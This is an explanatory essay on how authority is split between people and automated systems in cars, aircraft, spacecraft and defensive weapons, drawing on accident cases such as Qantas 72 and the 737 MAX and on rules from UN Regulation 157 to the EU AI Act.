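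Regulation No. 157 begins by stating that the driver can override the system at any time, but its detailed provisions allow exceptions. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching the system off until the danger has passed. It may also reduce or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. So the driver can override the system for almost the whole journey, but may lose some of that authority in the few seconds when driver and system are most likely to disagree.

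### Inagaki and Sheridan's objection

In 2019, Inagaki and Sheridan criticised the definition of conditional automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, had published three years earlier. Under that definition, the driver was the fallback. The car would issue a request for the driver to take over, then switch its automation off an appropriate time later, assuming the driver would be ready. Inagaki and Sheridan asked what happens when the driver isn't ready, and compared several ways to word the request, drawing on the ten-step scale.

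Let $r$ be the probability that the driver resumes control in time, $a$ the benefit when that happens, $b$ the benefit when the car brings itself to a safe stop, and $c$ the cost of a moving car that nobody is controlling. In SAE's version, the car switches off whether or not the driver responds. In the level 5 version, it switches off only once it has confirmed that the driver is driving, and otherwise stops safely. In the level 6 version, the driver can refuse the request, with probability $v$, and the car then stops safely, but it switches off if the driver says nothing. The expected values are

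$$U_{\text{SAE}} = ra-(1-r)c$$
$$U_{5} = ra+(1-r)b$$
$$U_{6} = ra+vb-(1-r-v)c$$

Level 5 ranks first, followed by level 6 and then SAE's version. Level 6.5, which tells the driver to take over at once and switches off almost immediately, ranks last. Level 5 beats SAE's version by $(1-r)(b+c)$, so the two are equal only if every driver responds.

They proposed either adding a level between SAE's Level 3 and Level 4, using a definition from SAE's 2014 edition, or changing Level 3 so that the car stops itself when the driver doesn't respond. They also suggested that the driver and the car could share the steering during the handover, so that control passes gradually.

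Inagaki and Sheridan describe their result as a mathematical proof that SAE's level 3 may not be a meaningful target. The algebra is sound, but it mostly restates an assumption that is hard to deny, that a controlled stop is better than an uncontrolled car. The result is an argument against a system that switches off whether or not the driver has taken over, but a much weaker one against asking an inattentive driver for help. With Regulation No. 157, adopted the following year, the UN forum in effect accepted the objection and addressed it. Under the regulation, the system keeps driving during the request, hands over only when the driver is holding the wheel and paying attention, and otherwise stops the car. This is very close to Inagaki and Sheridan's level 5.

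This answer depends on how safely the car can stop. A car stopped on a hard shoulder is fairly safe, but one stopped in a motorway lane at night may be hit from behind, and after a severe failure the car may not manage a controlled stop at all. The model also treats every takeover as equally good, though a driver can look at the road and hold the wheel without understanding the situation.

Another of their results concerns a car that brakes gently as it makes the request, which gives the driver more time and makes a response more likely. With level 5, the higher response rate changes the expected value by the increase in $r$ multiplied by $(a-b)$. If the car handles emergencies better than the driver, $b$ is larger than $a$, and encouraging more drivers to take over lowers the expected value. Slower driving should make both outcomes safer, so the braking itself is probably still worthwhile.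 But if $b$ is larger than $a$, the car should stop without asking the driver.

### The new rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted broader rules that also cover cars with no driver. The rules separate features that need a person as a fallback from features that do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle software company AUTOCRYPT. When a car that needs a fallback person gets no response from that person, it must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as a full stop with the parking brake on, which might be in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space.

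The new rules depend less on fixed numbers such as the 10 s wait. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is reasonable, and keep monitoring the cars in use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* noted that the draft global version set no quantitative performance requirements and would not change American law by itself. Having fewer fixed numbers lets designers fit the waiting period to the situation, but makes it harder for an outsider to check whether they have allowed enough time.

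UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the regulation should take effect in about a month. Regulation No. 185, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale, cannot come into force before late January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless objections block it within six months of notification. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations in June, and the Council of the EU had listed No. 157 among those due for changes, so parts of the 2023 sequence may change too.

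### Where waiting is not safe

A reactor can shut down and a car can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. At cruising altitude it has height to spare, and an emergency descent or a steady course can give the crew several minutes, though even that may not be enough. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the surprised crew had to take over. They stalled the aircraft and never recovered.

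Near the ground, an aircraft has no safe state in which to wait for a human decision. There is no time for an unconscious F-16 pilot to wake up when the jet is diving at a hillside, or for an airliner's crew to deliberate when an engine has failed past V1. Continuing the takeoff eventually gives the crew time to plan a landing, but a person or an automated system must first make that choice correctly.

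A spacecraft can wait for human help during some parts of a mission but not others. When a probe detects a fault, it normally enters a safe mode, pointing its solar panels at the Sun or its antenna at the Earth, and waits for instructions. When Cassini reached Saturn in 2004, however, it had to fire its engine for 96 minutes to enter orbit, and a radio signal took 84 minutes to reach the Earth. If it had stopped to wait for help, it would have flown past the planet. Its engineers therefore programmed it to carry on through faults and to switch to a backup engine if the first one failed.

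## When the machine with authority is wrong

Cassini's engineers had years to work out what might go wrong during a single engine burn, and the burn succeeded. Designers of airliners and cars have to give a machine authority over situations they cannot list as completely. A situation may arise that nobody thought of, or a sensor may report an emergency that does not exist, in which case the machine's response may be the only danger.

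### What designers cannot foresee

Billings wanted a capable person in the cockpit because digital devices fail in ways that nobody predicts, and Woods had seen technicians rescue a diagnosis program that could not handle the faults it was given. Woods and Erik Hollnagel generalised the point in a 2006 book, writing that computers are literal-minded, while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. They named this contrast after Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, recalls that Wiener compared the computer to the golem, a monster of Jewish legend that carries out its instructions even when the result is not what its owner wants.

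Designers who give a machine final authority decide in advance for every situation in which it will act. They can test the situations they imagine, but they do not know what the machine will do in the others or how often those will arise, so they cannot include them in a calculation of expected loss. In the takeoff model, the machine was the better choice after V1 until the calculation included an aircraft too damaged to fly. A person on the spot may notice something the designers left out.

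A software error can also endanger more flights than a pilot's misjudgement in an emergency, because the same flaw is present in the flight computer of every aircraft of that type until somebody finds it.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, arguing that their field has treated the variability of human performance as a defect to remove by training, procedures and automation, although systems work only because people vary what they do. Work as designers imagine it always differs from work as people do it, and people adapt to make up for the difference. One of their examples is a 1996 study of new monitoring equipment for heart surgery. Before each operation, staff labelled and zeroed every channel and built a screen layout that let the anaesthetic team follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The teams came to call this the "normal" screen, although they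 had to set it up each time.

This is convincing about how work gets done over a day, but less so about emergencies that last a few seconds. The surgical staff adapted the monitor before the operation, when they had time to experiment. They also knew what the monitor did and what they needed from it, whereas a pilot facing an unexpected action by a flight computer may know neither.

### Qantas Flight 72

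On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board. Like the A320, the A330 has flight computers that lower the nose if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too high. Three separate units supply the computers with data. The Australian accident report *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011) reconstructs what happened when one of the three began sending brief false values.

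| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:40:26 | One unit starts sending false values |
| 12:40:28 | The autopilot disconnects and the captain flies by hand |
| 12:42:27 | The flight computers push the nose down to 8.4° below the horizon |
| 12:45:08 | They push it down again, to 3.5° |
| 13:32 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth |

In the two minutes before the first dive, the crew heard warnings that the aircraft was stalling and that it was flying too fast. The captain saw that his own display was fluctuating while the first officer's and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by those. Correctly identifying the false data did not help him when the nose dropped. He pulled back on the stick immediately, but the ATSB found that the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

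The computers should have ignored the false values. For most measurements they used the middle value from the three units, which a single faulty unit cannot distort much. For the angle of attack they used the average of units 1 and 2, because of aerodynamic problems with the sensors' positions, and compared all three to catch errors. If unit 1 or 2 differed from the others, the computers kept using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next value without checking it properly, so a second false value arriving 1.2 seconds after the first got through. Before the first dive, that value was 50.6°. Averaged with a normal reading of about 2°, it gave 26°, whereas the middle value would have been about 2°. The computers responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling.

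Airbus introduced the flaw when it rewrote this part of the software after flight tests exposed a problem with the original version. Reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment all missed it. Analysts had worked partly from lists of the ways each component could fail, and this failure was not on those lists. The failure has occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation. In one of those cases, in 2006, false stall warnings continued for half an hour without affecting the flight path.

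The accident is therefore good evidence that designers cannot foresee everything, but weaker evidence that an immediate override would have protected the passengers. The flight recorder measured a peak of −0.8 g. At that acceleration, an unbelted passenger with a metre of space overhead hits the ceiling in about half a second, before most pilots could have reacted. Seat belts would have done more to protect passengers, and at least 60 of those seated were not wearing theirs.

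The investigators also thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed the aircraft. The command was already close to the strongest the computers could give, and the computers would have switched off the relevant protection after two dives. The flaw would have had no effect below 500 feet. It had caused one such event in 28 million flying hours, which was within the limit regulators set for failures of that severity.

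### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the A330 pilot, who could not stop the automation at once, the 737 MAX pilot could, at least in theory, and Boeing's safety case relied on this.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the tailplane to push the nose back down. It acted only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. According to the American accident investigators' report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their usual trim switches, which adjust the tailplane so that pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. But if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. It relied on a single angle-of-attack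 sensor, although the aircraft had two.

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement sensor that read 21° too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening, according to the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. He told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect the tailplane's electric motor. They then flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the tailplane by hand. This is the kind of improvised rescue Hollnagel and Dekker have in mind. But the captain did not mention the switches when he reported the faults.

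The next morning, the same aircraft took off as Flight 610 with a different crew. As it left the ground, the control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the captain countered it each time. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, and the controller was giving the crew new headings.

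The captain then handed over the controls without explaining how much he had been trimming. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, an eight-second MCAS activation then moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. As MCAS kept activating, he had to pull with up to 103 lb of force and still could not hold the aircraft up. All 189 people on board died.

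The crew might have understood the fault sooner if they had seen a message that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant every MAX to have this message, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. The pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS. KNKT also found weaknesses in the crew's coordination and the first officer's knowledge of the checklists, so poor design was not the only cause.

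After that crash, American regulators instructed pilots to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so when a faulty sensor set off MCAS shortly after takeoff. The switches stopped the tailplane from moving but left it in a position that still forced the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column. The flight recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests the crew had turned the switches back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

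### An override that justified a weaker machine

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise the movement and correct it. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a more serious rating would have led to a more rigorous analysis, which could have exposed the problems.

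Test pilots in Boeing's simulator had faced only the moving tailplane. The tests did not include the false sensor reading that might cause the movement, so the pilots did not have to cope with a shaking column and conflicting instruments at the same time. Boeing also did not test repeated activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

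The table compares assumed response times with those that crews achieved. The last column is a rough calculation from the first MCAS-like movement on Flight 610, when the trim changed by 2.3 units in ten seconds.

| | Time to respond | Movement to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | 3 s | 0.7 units |
| Federal guidelines, according to the House committee staff | 4 s | 0.9 units |
| Both Lion Air crews | About 8 s | 1.8 units |
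| A Boeing test pilot in a simulator | More than 10 s | 2.3 units |

The eight-second figure comes from NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The test pilot, who had far more reason than an airline pilot to expect the fault, called the result catastrophic.

Supporters of human authority can fairly say that the machine was wrong in both crashes and that the pilots were right to resist it. A crew on the same aircraft had survived because somebody in the cockpit understood what to do. MCAS was meant to improve the aircraft's handling, not to respond to an emergency that humans were too slow to handle, so the argument for machine authority just before a collision or after V1 never applied to it.

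But the crashes also support the other side, because the safeguard against a confusing fault was a fast response from the pilots. They had the formal right to override MCAS at any time, and Boeing justified making MCAS depend on one sensor by assuming that they would. If Boeing had assumed that nobody would respond for ten seconds, it would have had to design MCAS differently. A rule that the human is always in command can therefore make the machine less safe if designers count on the human to catch its errors.

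### Cars that brake for nothing

Automatic braking in cars goes wrong much more often than either of these aircraft systems did, but usually does much less harm. The system may mistake a bridge, a railway crossing or a parked car on a bend for an obstacle in its path.

The American road safety agency has investigated several models after drivers complained.

| Models | Cars covered | Reports |
|---|---|---|
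| Nissan Rogue, 2017 to 2018 | About 550,000 | 14 crashes and 5 injuries when the investigation opened in 2019 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021 to 2022 | About 416,000 | 354 complaints in nine months, with no known crashes, by February 2022 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | About 1.7 million in 2022, extended to about 3 million in 2024 | 278 complaints by February 2022, and dozens of crashes by 2024 |

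The Tesla complaints were about braking while the driver was using assistance features such as adaptive cruise control, so not all of them were failures of emergency braking.

These figures don't show how often the systems brake without reason. The Tesla figure works out at about one complaint for every 1,200 cars in nine months, but most drivers whose car brakes unexpectedly probably never tell the government. On the other hand, some drivers who complain may have missed a real hazard, and Honda suggested that some of its customers did not understand the system's limits. A better measure of the harm would compare how often cars with and without automatic braking are hit from behind.

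The American rule of 2024 includes two tests for unwanted braking. The car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking appreciably. These tests are sensible, but they cover only situations that regulators anticipated, and a system that brakes for shadows could pass both.

### How an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Unwanted braking is hard to eliminate because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of cars has 10 million encounters with possible obstacles. In 100 of them, a collision is coming and the driver will not brake in time. The detector detects 99% of these emergencies and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless encounters.

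It brakes correctly 99 times and wrongly about 1,000 times. If $\pi$ is the share of encounters that are real emergencies, $s$ the chance of detecting one and $f$ the chance of a false alarm in a harmless encounter, the chance that a given activation is correct is

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{activation})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{99}{99+1000}\approx 9\%$$

91% of activations are false, although the detector is right in more than 99.9% of encounters. A driver who has experienced only false activations could reasonably think the system is useless, even though it prevents 99 out of 100 collisions.

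Whether this is a good system depends on how much harm each false activation does. Engineers could set the detector to require stronger evidence before braking. Suppose it then detects only 80 of the 100 emergencies, but brakes wrongly only 50 times. If a collision does 100 units of harm, the net benefit of each setting is as follows.

| Cost of each false activation | Sensitive setting (99 caught, 1,000 false) | Cautious setting (80 caught, 50 false) |
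|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 9,400 | 7,975 |
| 5 units | 4,900 | 7,750 |
| 12 units | −2,100 | 7,400 |

The two settings are equally good when a false activation does an average of 2 units of harm. It would do that much if one unwanted stop in 50 led to a crash as bad as those the system prevents and the rest did no harm. The average harm is probably lower than that on an empty road and could be higher in dense, fast traffic, so a car that can sense what is behind it could switch between the two settings.

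The same reasoning explains why a false activation rate can be tolerable in one machine and unacceptable in another. An unnecessary climb usually ruins a fighter pilot's attack run. A false MCAS activation could destroy the aircraft, while a correct one only improved its handling.

### How people change around the machine

Even a machine that works as designed can cause an accident if the operator misunderstands it. Sheridan describes the crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot wanted to descend faster, but selected a mode that made the autopilot start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode where it no longer controlled the speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed, and the aircraft became too slow. At 100 feet the crew tried to abandon the landing, but the aircraft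 hit the seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died.

Better training on the throttle's modes might have prevented this automation surprise, but Sheridan also asks whether some systems are too complex for busy people to understand when they need to.

People also come to rely on devices that were only there to catch their mistakes. Billings notes that designers meant altitude alerts and takeoff warnings as a backup, but that after years of dependable service some had in effect become the main safeguard. The crew at Detroit had apparently not checked their flaps before takeoff, nor had a Delta crew at Dallas the following year, and the takeoff warning failed in both cases.

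Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crews forget the flaps on one takeoff in 10,000 and that the warning fails one time in 1,000. Both happen on one takeoff in 10 million. If crews come to trust the warning and forget the flaps on one takeoff in 100, the rate of both happening rises to one in 100,000. That is a hundred times worse than the designers expected, but still ten times better than careful crews with no warning. On these numbers, the warning would do more harm than good only if crews forgot the flaps on more than one takeoff in ten. So reliance is a reason to expect less benefit from a backup than its designers claim, but usually not a reason to remove it.

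Loss of skill depends more on what the machine does in ordinary operation. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A system that acts only in the last second before a crash leaves its operator to do this work on every trip, so it should erode skill much less than an autopilot that flies for hours.

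### Which safeguards work

Independent sensors are the most obvious protection against false data. With two sensors, a computer can detect that they disagree but cannot tell which is right, so the safe response is usually to do nothing. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5°. With three, a computer can reject a faulty reading that disagrees with the other two. Airbus changed the A330's software after the Qantas accident so that, according to the ATSB, false data from any one unit cannot affect the calculation.

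Voting among sensors fails when one cause disables several of them together. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same angle as the aircraft climbed away from Bilbao. The computers used the readings from the two that agreed, rejected the one that still worked, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute before the crew stopped the descent by pulling back on the stick, and they had to keep pulling until they switched off part of the air data system. A fourth sensor of the same kind might not have helped. A different kind of measurement, such as a check of the angle of attack against the aircraft's speed and attitude, is more likely to expose the error.

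Limits on how hard and how long the machine can act can work even when the cause of the fault is unknown. They are the main reason the Qantas flight ended with injuries rather than a crash. But designers have to limit the total effect as well as each action. MCAS moved the tailplane for no more than about ten seconds at a time, but it could do so repeatedly. The revised version acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Limits also reduce the benefit when the machine is right. A car that can use only half its braking force in an emergency needs twice the distance to stop once the brakes are on.

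A clear announcement helps if people have time to use it. The Lion Air crew had several minutes in which a message about the sensors could have changed what they did. The Qantas crew had plenty of messages, but most were false, and the crew could not silence the alarms or clear the list. After the MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended tools that show pilots which action is most urgent when many alerts appear together. Such a tool would be better than a longer list of faults, but it needs some way to recognise bad data, or it will recommend the wrong action.

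The last safeguard is an override that works when people do what comes naturally. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric motor from tilting the tailplane nose-down. Boeing bypassed this for MCAS because a pilot at a high angle of attack would often be pulling back already, which would have switched MCAS off just when it was supposed to work. The cutout switches remained, but they also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, leaving them with a hand wheel that is very hard to turn at high speed. A better override would have stopped MCAS but let the pilots keep the electric trim to reverse its effects.

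Sheridan warns that switching off the automation is harder than it looks, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, sometimes much more than designers expect. An override therefore has to fit into the time available, like any other human response. The crew that flew the faulty Lion Air aircraft to Jakarta had enough time, but the Qantas captain did not, and his unbelted passengers had to depend on the limits the designers had built into the software 16 years earlier.

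## Who is responsible, and how rules write the exception

For about two seconds, the Qantas A330 did not respond to its captain's stick, yet he remained legally responsible for the aircraft and everyone on it. Many defenders of human-centred automation think nobody should be responsible for an aircraft they cannot control, which is one of their main reasons for insisting that the human keep final authority.

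### From responsibility to authority

The argument starts from Billings's premise that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the flight. Inagaki and Sheridan describe the same reasoning about human-machine systems in general, where people assume that operators are responsible for safety and therefore treat them as being in command. It has three steps:

1. The operator answers for what happens.
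2. Nobody should have to answer for something they had no authority to change.
3. So the operator must have the authority to change it.

Most people would accept step 2 as a principle of fairness. But it also supports another conclusion, that if safety requires a machine to have authority for a few seconds, the operator should not have to answer for what it does in those seconds. Step 3 follows only if step 1 is fixed, and legislators can change who answers for an accident.

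Authority also does little to help someone who has no time to use it. In the braking example, giving the driver sole authority over the brakes would satisfy step 3, but the driver would still react too late, crash and get the blame. Inagaki and Sheridan write that it may not be wise to blame people in such cases just because they had full authority.

A better reason to keep responsibility with the operator is that people who expect blame have an incentive to pay attention. That incentive works over a whole journey, but it can't speed up a reaction in the last second.

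### Who answers for two seconds of machine authority

Suppose a car's automatic brake takes over for two seconds and the car behind runs into it. One possible answer is that the driver of the braking car is responsible, as at every other moment of the journey. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan point out that automatic braking would not be permissible if this meant that the human must always be in control. (Since 2022, an amendment has allowed an approved automated driving system to satisfy the requirement for a driver, subject to national law.)

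Keeping responsibility with the driver gives victims somebody to sue and stops drivers from using the machine as an excuse. But it can encourage companies to rely on the driver too much. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 s before the impact, but the software did not recognise an imminent collision until 1.2 s before. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when the computer was driving. Uber's own software then delayed hard braking for one second to avoid unnecessary stops.

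Like the designers of the 737 MAX, Uber's designers counted on a human to make up for a weakness in the machine. The safety driver was supposed to deal with emergencies, but she was looking at her phone. An attentive driver would probably have had time to respond, so she was partly to blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

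Another answer is that responsibility moves to the designer or owner, because the designer decided when the machine would act and the owner put it on the road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an approved self-driving feature drives, and makes the company behind the feature answerable to the regulator. German law has long made a vehicle's keeper liable for damage without proof of fault.

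The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that makers cannot be held responsible for what machines do when the machines learn during use, because the makers cannot predict their behaviour. He called this a responsibility gap. An emergency brake that runs fixed software does not create this gap, but a maker who is held responsible for wrong braking, and not for a failure to brake, has a reason to make the brake act too rarely.

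A third view puts responsibility on whoever approved the transfer of control in advance, such as the pilot who armed the autofeathering system. This person had time to think, unlike anyone in the emergency. But approval means little if the person did not know when the machine would act. If automatic braking is on by default, the manufacturer's engineers and the regulator approved it, and the driver may never have done so.

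These answers conflict only if one party has to be responsible for everything. If the brake responded to a shadow, the maker should be responsible for the detector. If it responded to a queue that the driver missed while texting, the driver should be responsible for texting. In either case, the driver behind may have been too close. All three made their choices before the two seconds began, so someone can be responsible for the outcome without having had control during the takeover. To assign responsibility, investigators need a record of whether the driver or the system was driving, and the UN rules for automated lane keeping require the car to keep one.

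### When responsibility exceeds ability

In 2012, Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who work on automated vehicles in Germany, set out how ability, authority, control and responsibility should fit together. Ability here means having the skill and resources to act, including the time, and control means actually influencing what happens. Flemisch and colleagues require that

$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}$$

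Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for a task they have no authority over. Control should go to whoever has enough ability and authority, and whoever had more control should bear more responsibility.

They also separate the authority to control the vehicle from the authority to change who controls it. An automatic brake that takes over without a request from the driver has both, at least briefly. The table applies their condition to a driver during such a takeover and assumes the driver remains responsible throughout.

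| The driver's | Before the takeover | During the takeover | Just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Enough, if attentive | None, because there is no time | Limited until the driver understands the situation |
| Authority | Full | Only to override | Full |
| Responsibility | Full | Full | Full |

During the takeover, the driver's authority, ability and responsibility are mismatched in two ways. The driver has the authority to override the automation but is unable to use that authority, and is responsible for more than they have the authority or ability to change. There can be another mismatch just afterwards if the driver gets control of the car back before they are ready.

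Flemisch and colleagues accepted the first of these breaks in HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars. The car could take control in an emergency too fast for the driver, but the driver kept the right to take it back because the law at the time required that drivers be able to override the automation. To prevent the break at the handover, the car gave up control only when it detected clear signs that the driver had taken it, such as hands on the wheel and force on the wheel or a pedal.

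Since a machine cannot be held responsible, Flemisch and colleagues assign its share of the responsibility to the people behind it. They compare this to riding a horse, which may react to a danger before the rider notices it. The rider keeps most of the responsibility, and the breeder or owner is responsible only if the horse behaves in a way nobody would accept from a horse.

This comparison suggests a reasonable division of responsibility for cars, but it also shows a limit of the condition. If the condition applies to each moment separately, it leaves out the engineers, who are not in the car. If it covers the whole life of the system, the engineers can fairly be held responsible for how the brake behaves, because they had the ability and authority to decide that.

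### Human judgement in American weapons policy

Commanders face the same problem with weapons that must shoot down incoming missiles. The American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012.

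The 2023 version may no longer be in force. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. On 24 July, with the update still pending, Tan (2026) called for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline for the update passed by the end of September.

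Under the 2023 directive, a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It allows the military to build such weapons, so a human does not have to approve each shot. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before it enters service. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

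Certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises are exempt from the senior reviews. These weapons may select and engage "materiel targets", such as missiles, to protect ships, vehicles or bases with people in them from "time-critical or saturation attacks". They still need realistic testing, a legal review and a design that allows appropriate human judgement.

Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both criticise the 2023 version for leaving the key phrase as unclear as it was in 2012. Human Rights Watch considers human judgement essential for complying with the laws of war, so it matters how much the directive requires. The vagueness has a purpose, because the right amount of judgement for a planned air strike is impossible when a missile is 30 s away. But the vagueness also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a weapon allows too little judgement.

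Officials sometimes describe a stricter policy than the written one. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised targeting doctrine under which AI could start actions while humans monitor it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The 2023 directive does not require that, and American warships have long been able to fire at missiles without a human approving each launch.

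### Aegis and the missiles that arrive together

Aegis, the combat system that can defend a warship automatically, has four settings. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes them in his 2018 book *Army of None*.

| Setting | What Aegis does | What the crew must do before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks targets and supports the crew | Direct the engagement and fire |
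| Semi-Auto | Works out how to hit the target | Decide and fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the engagement | Still take an action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at targets that meet preset criteria | Nothing, though they can stop it |

Only Auto-Special goes beyond level 5 on the ten-step scale. The crew sets the criteria beforehand, such as a target's speed, height and direction, and the captain decides when to use Auto-Special. They delegate the decision in advance and can know what they are delegating. A separate switch blocks all launches, whatever the setting.

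A simplified example shows why a crew might need it. Suppose a missile skimming the sea at 700 m/s appears on radar 28 km away, so it will hit the ship in 40 s. If the ship's own missile averages 1,000 m/s and has to meet the attacker at least 5 km out, it must launch within about 28 s. A crew that takes 10 s over each decision can easily approve that launch. But if three missiles arrive together, the crew approves two launches in time and the third 2 s too late. A saturation attack can therefore leave too little time for human approval, even when each missile alone would leave enough.

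Human approval has also failed on an Aegis ship when the crew had minutes to decide. In July 1988, the captain of the USS *Vincennes* ordered his crew to fire on what he believed was an attacking Iranian fighter. It was an airliner, and all 290 people on board died. The navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while some of the crew reported that it was descending.

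### What the Patriot incidents show about the exemption

The Patriot, a land-based air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile aimed at its radar. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the crew had not been trained to spot false alarms.

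On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. According to Scharre, interference between Patriot radars had produced a false ballistic missile track. The crew received an order to ready their launchers, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they did so.

Defences of the kind the exemption covers have therefore failed in two ways. Humans decided to fire on the Tornado, but they had little to go on except the machine's wrong classification, and the crew died. The F/A-18's pilot died because the supervisors did not realise what their action would set off. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In a time-critical attack, however, the weapon fires automatically because people are too slow. Operators may be able to stop a second wrong launch, but the first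 may already have killed someone.

The exemption also depends on the attack being real, and most of what the Patriot systems detected in Iraq was friendly. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The panel reported that the system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

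This is sensible when there are many friendly aircraft and few missiles. In a heavy missile attack, the same change could cause more deaths than it prevented. Commanders can make this distinction under the 2023 directive, since supervised systems can have several modes, but the exemption does not require them to check how many friendly aircraft are nearby before choosing the automatic mode.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

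The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems, but for civilian ones it has its own requirement of human control. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
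- remain aware that they may trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

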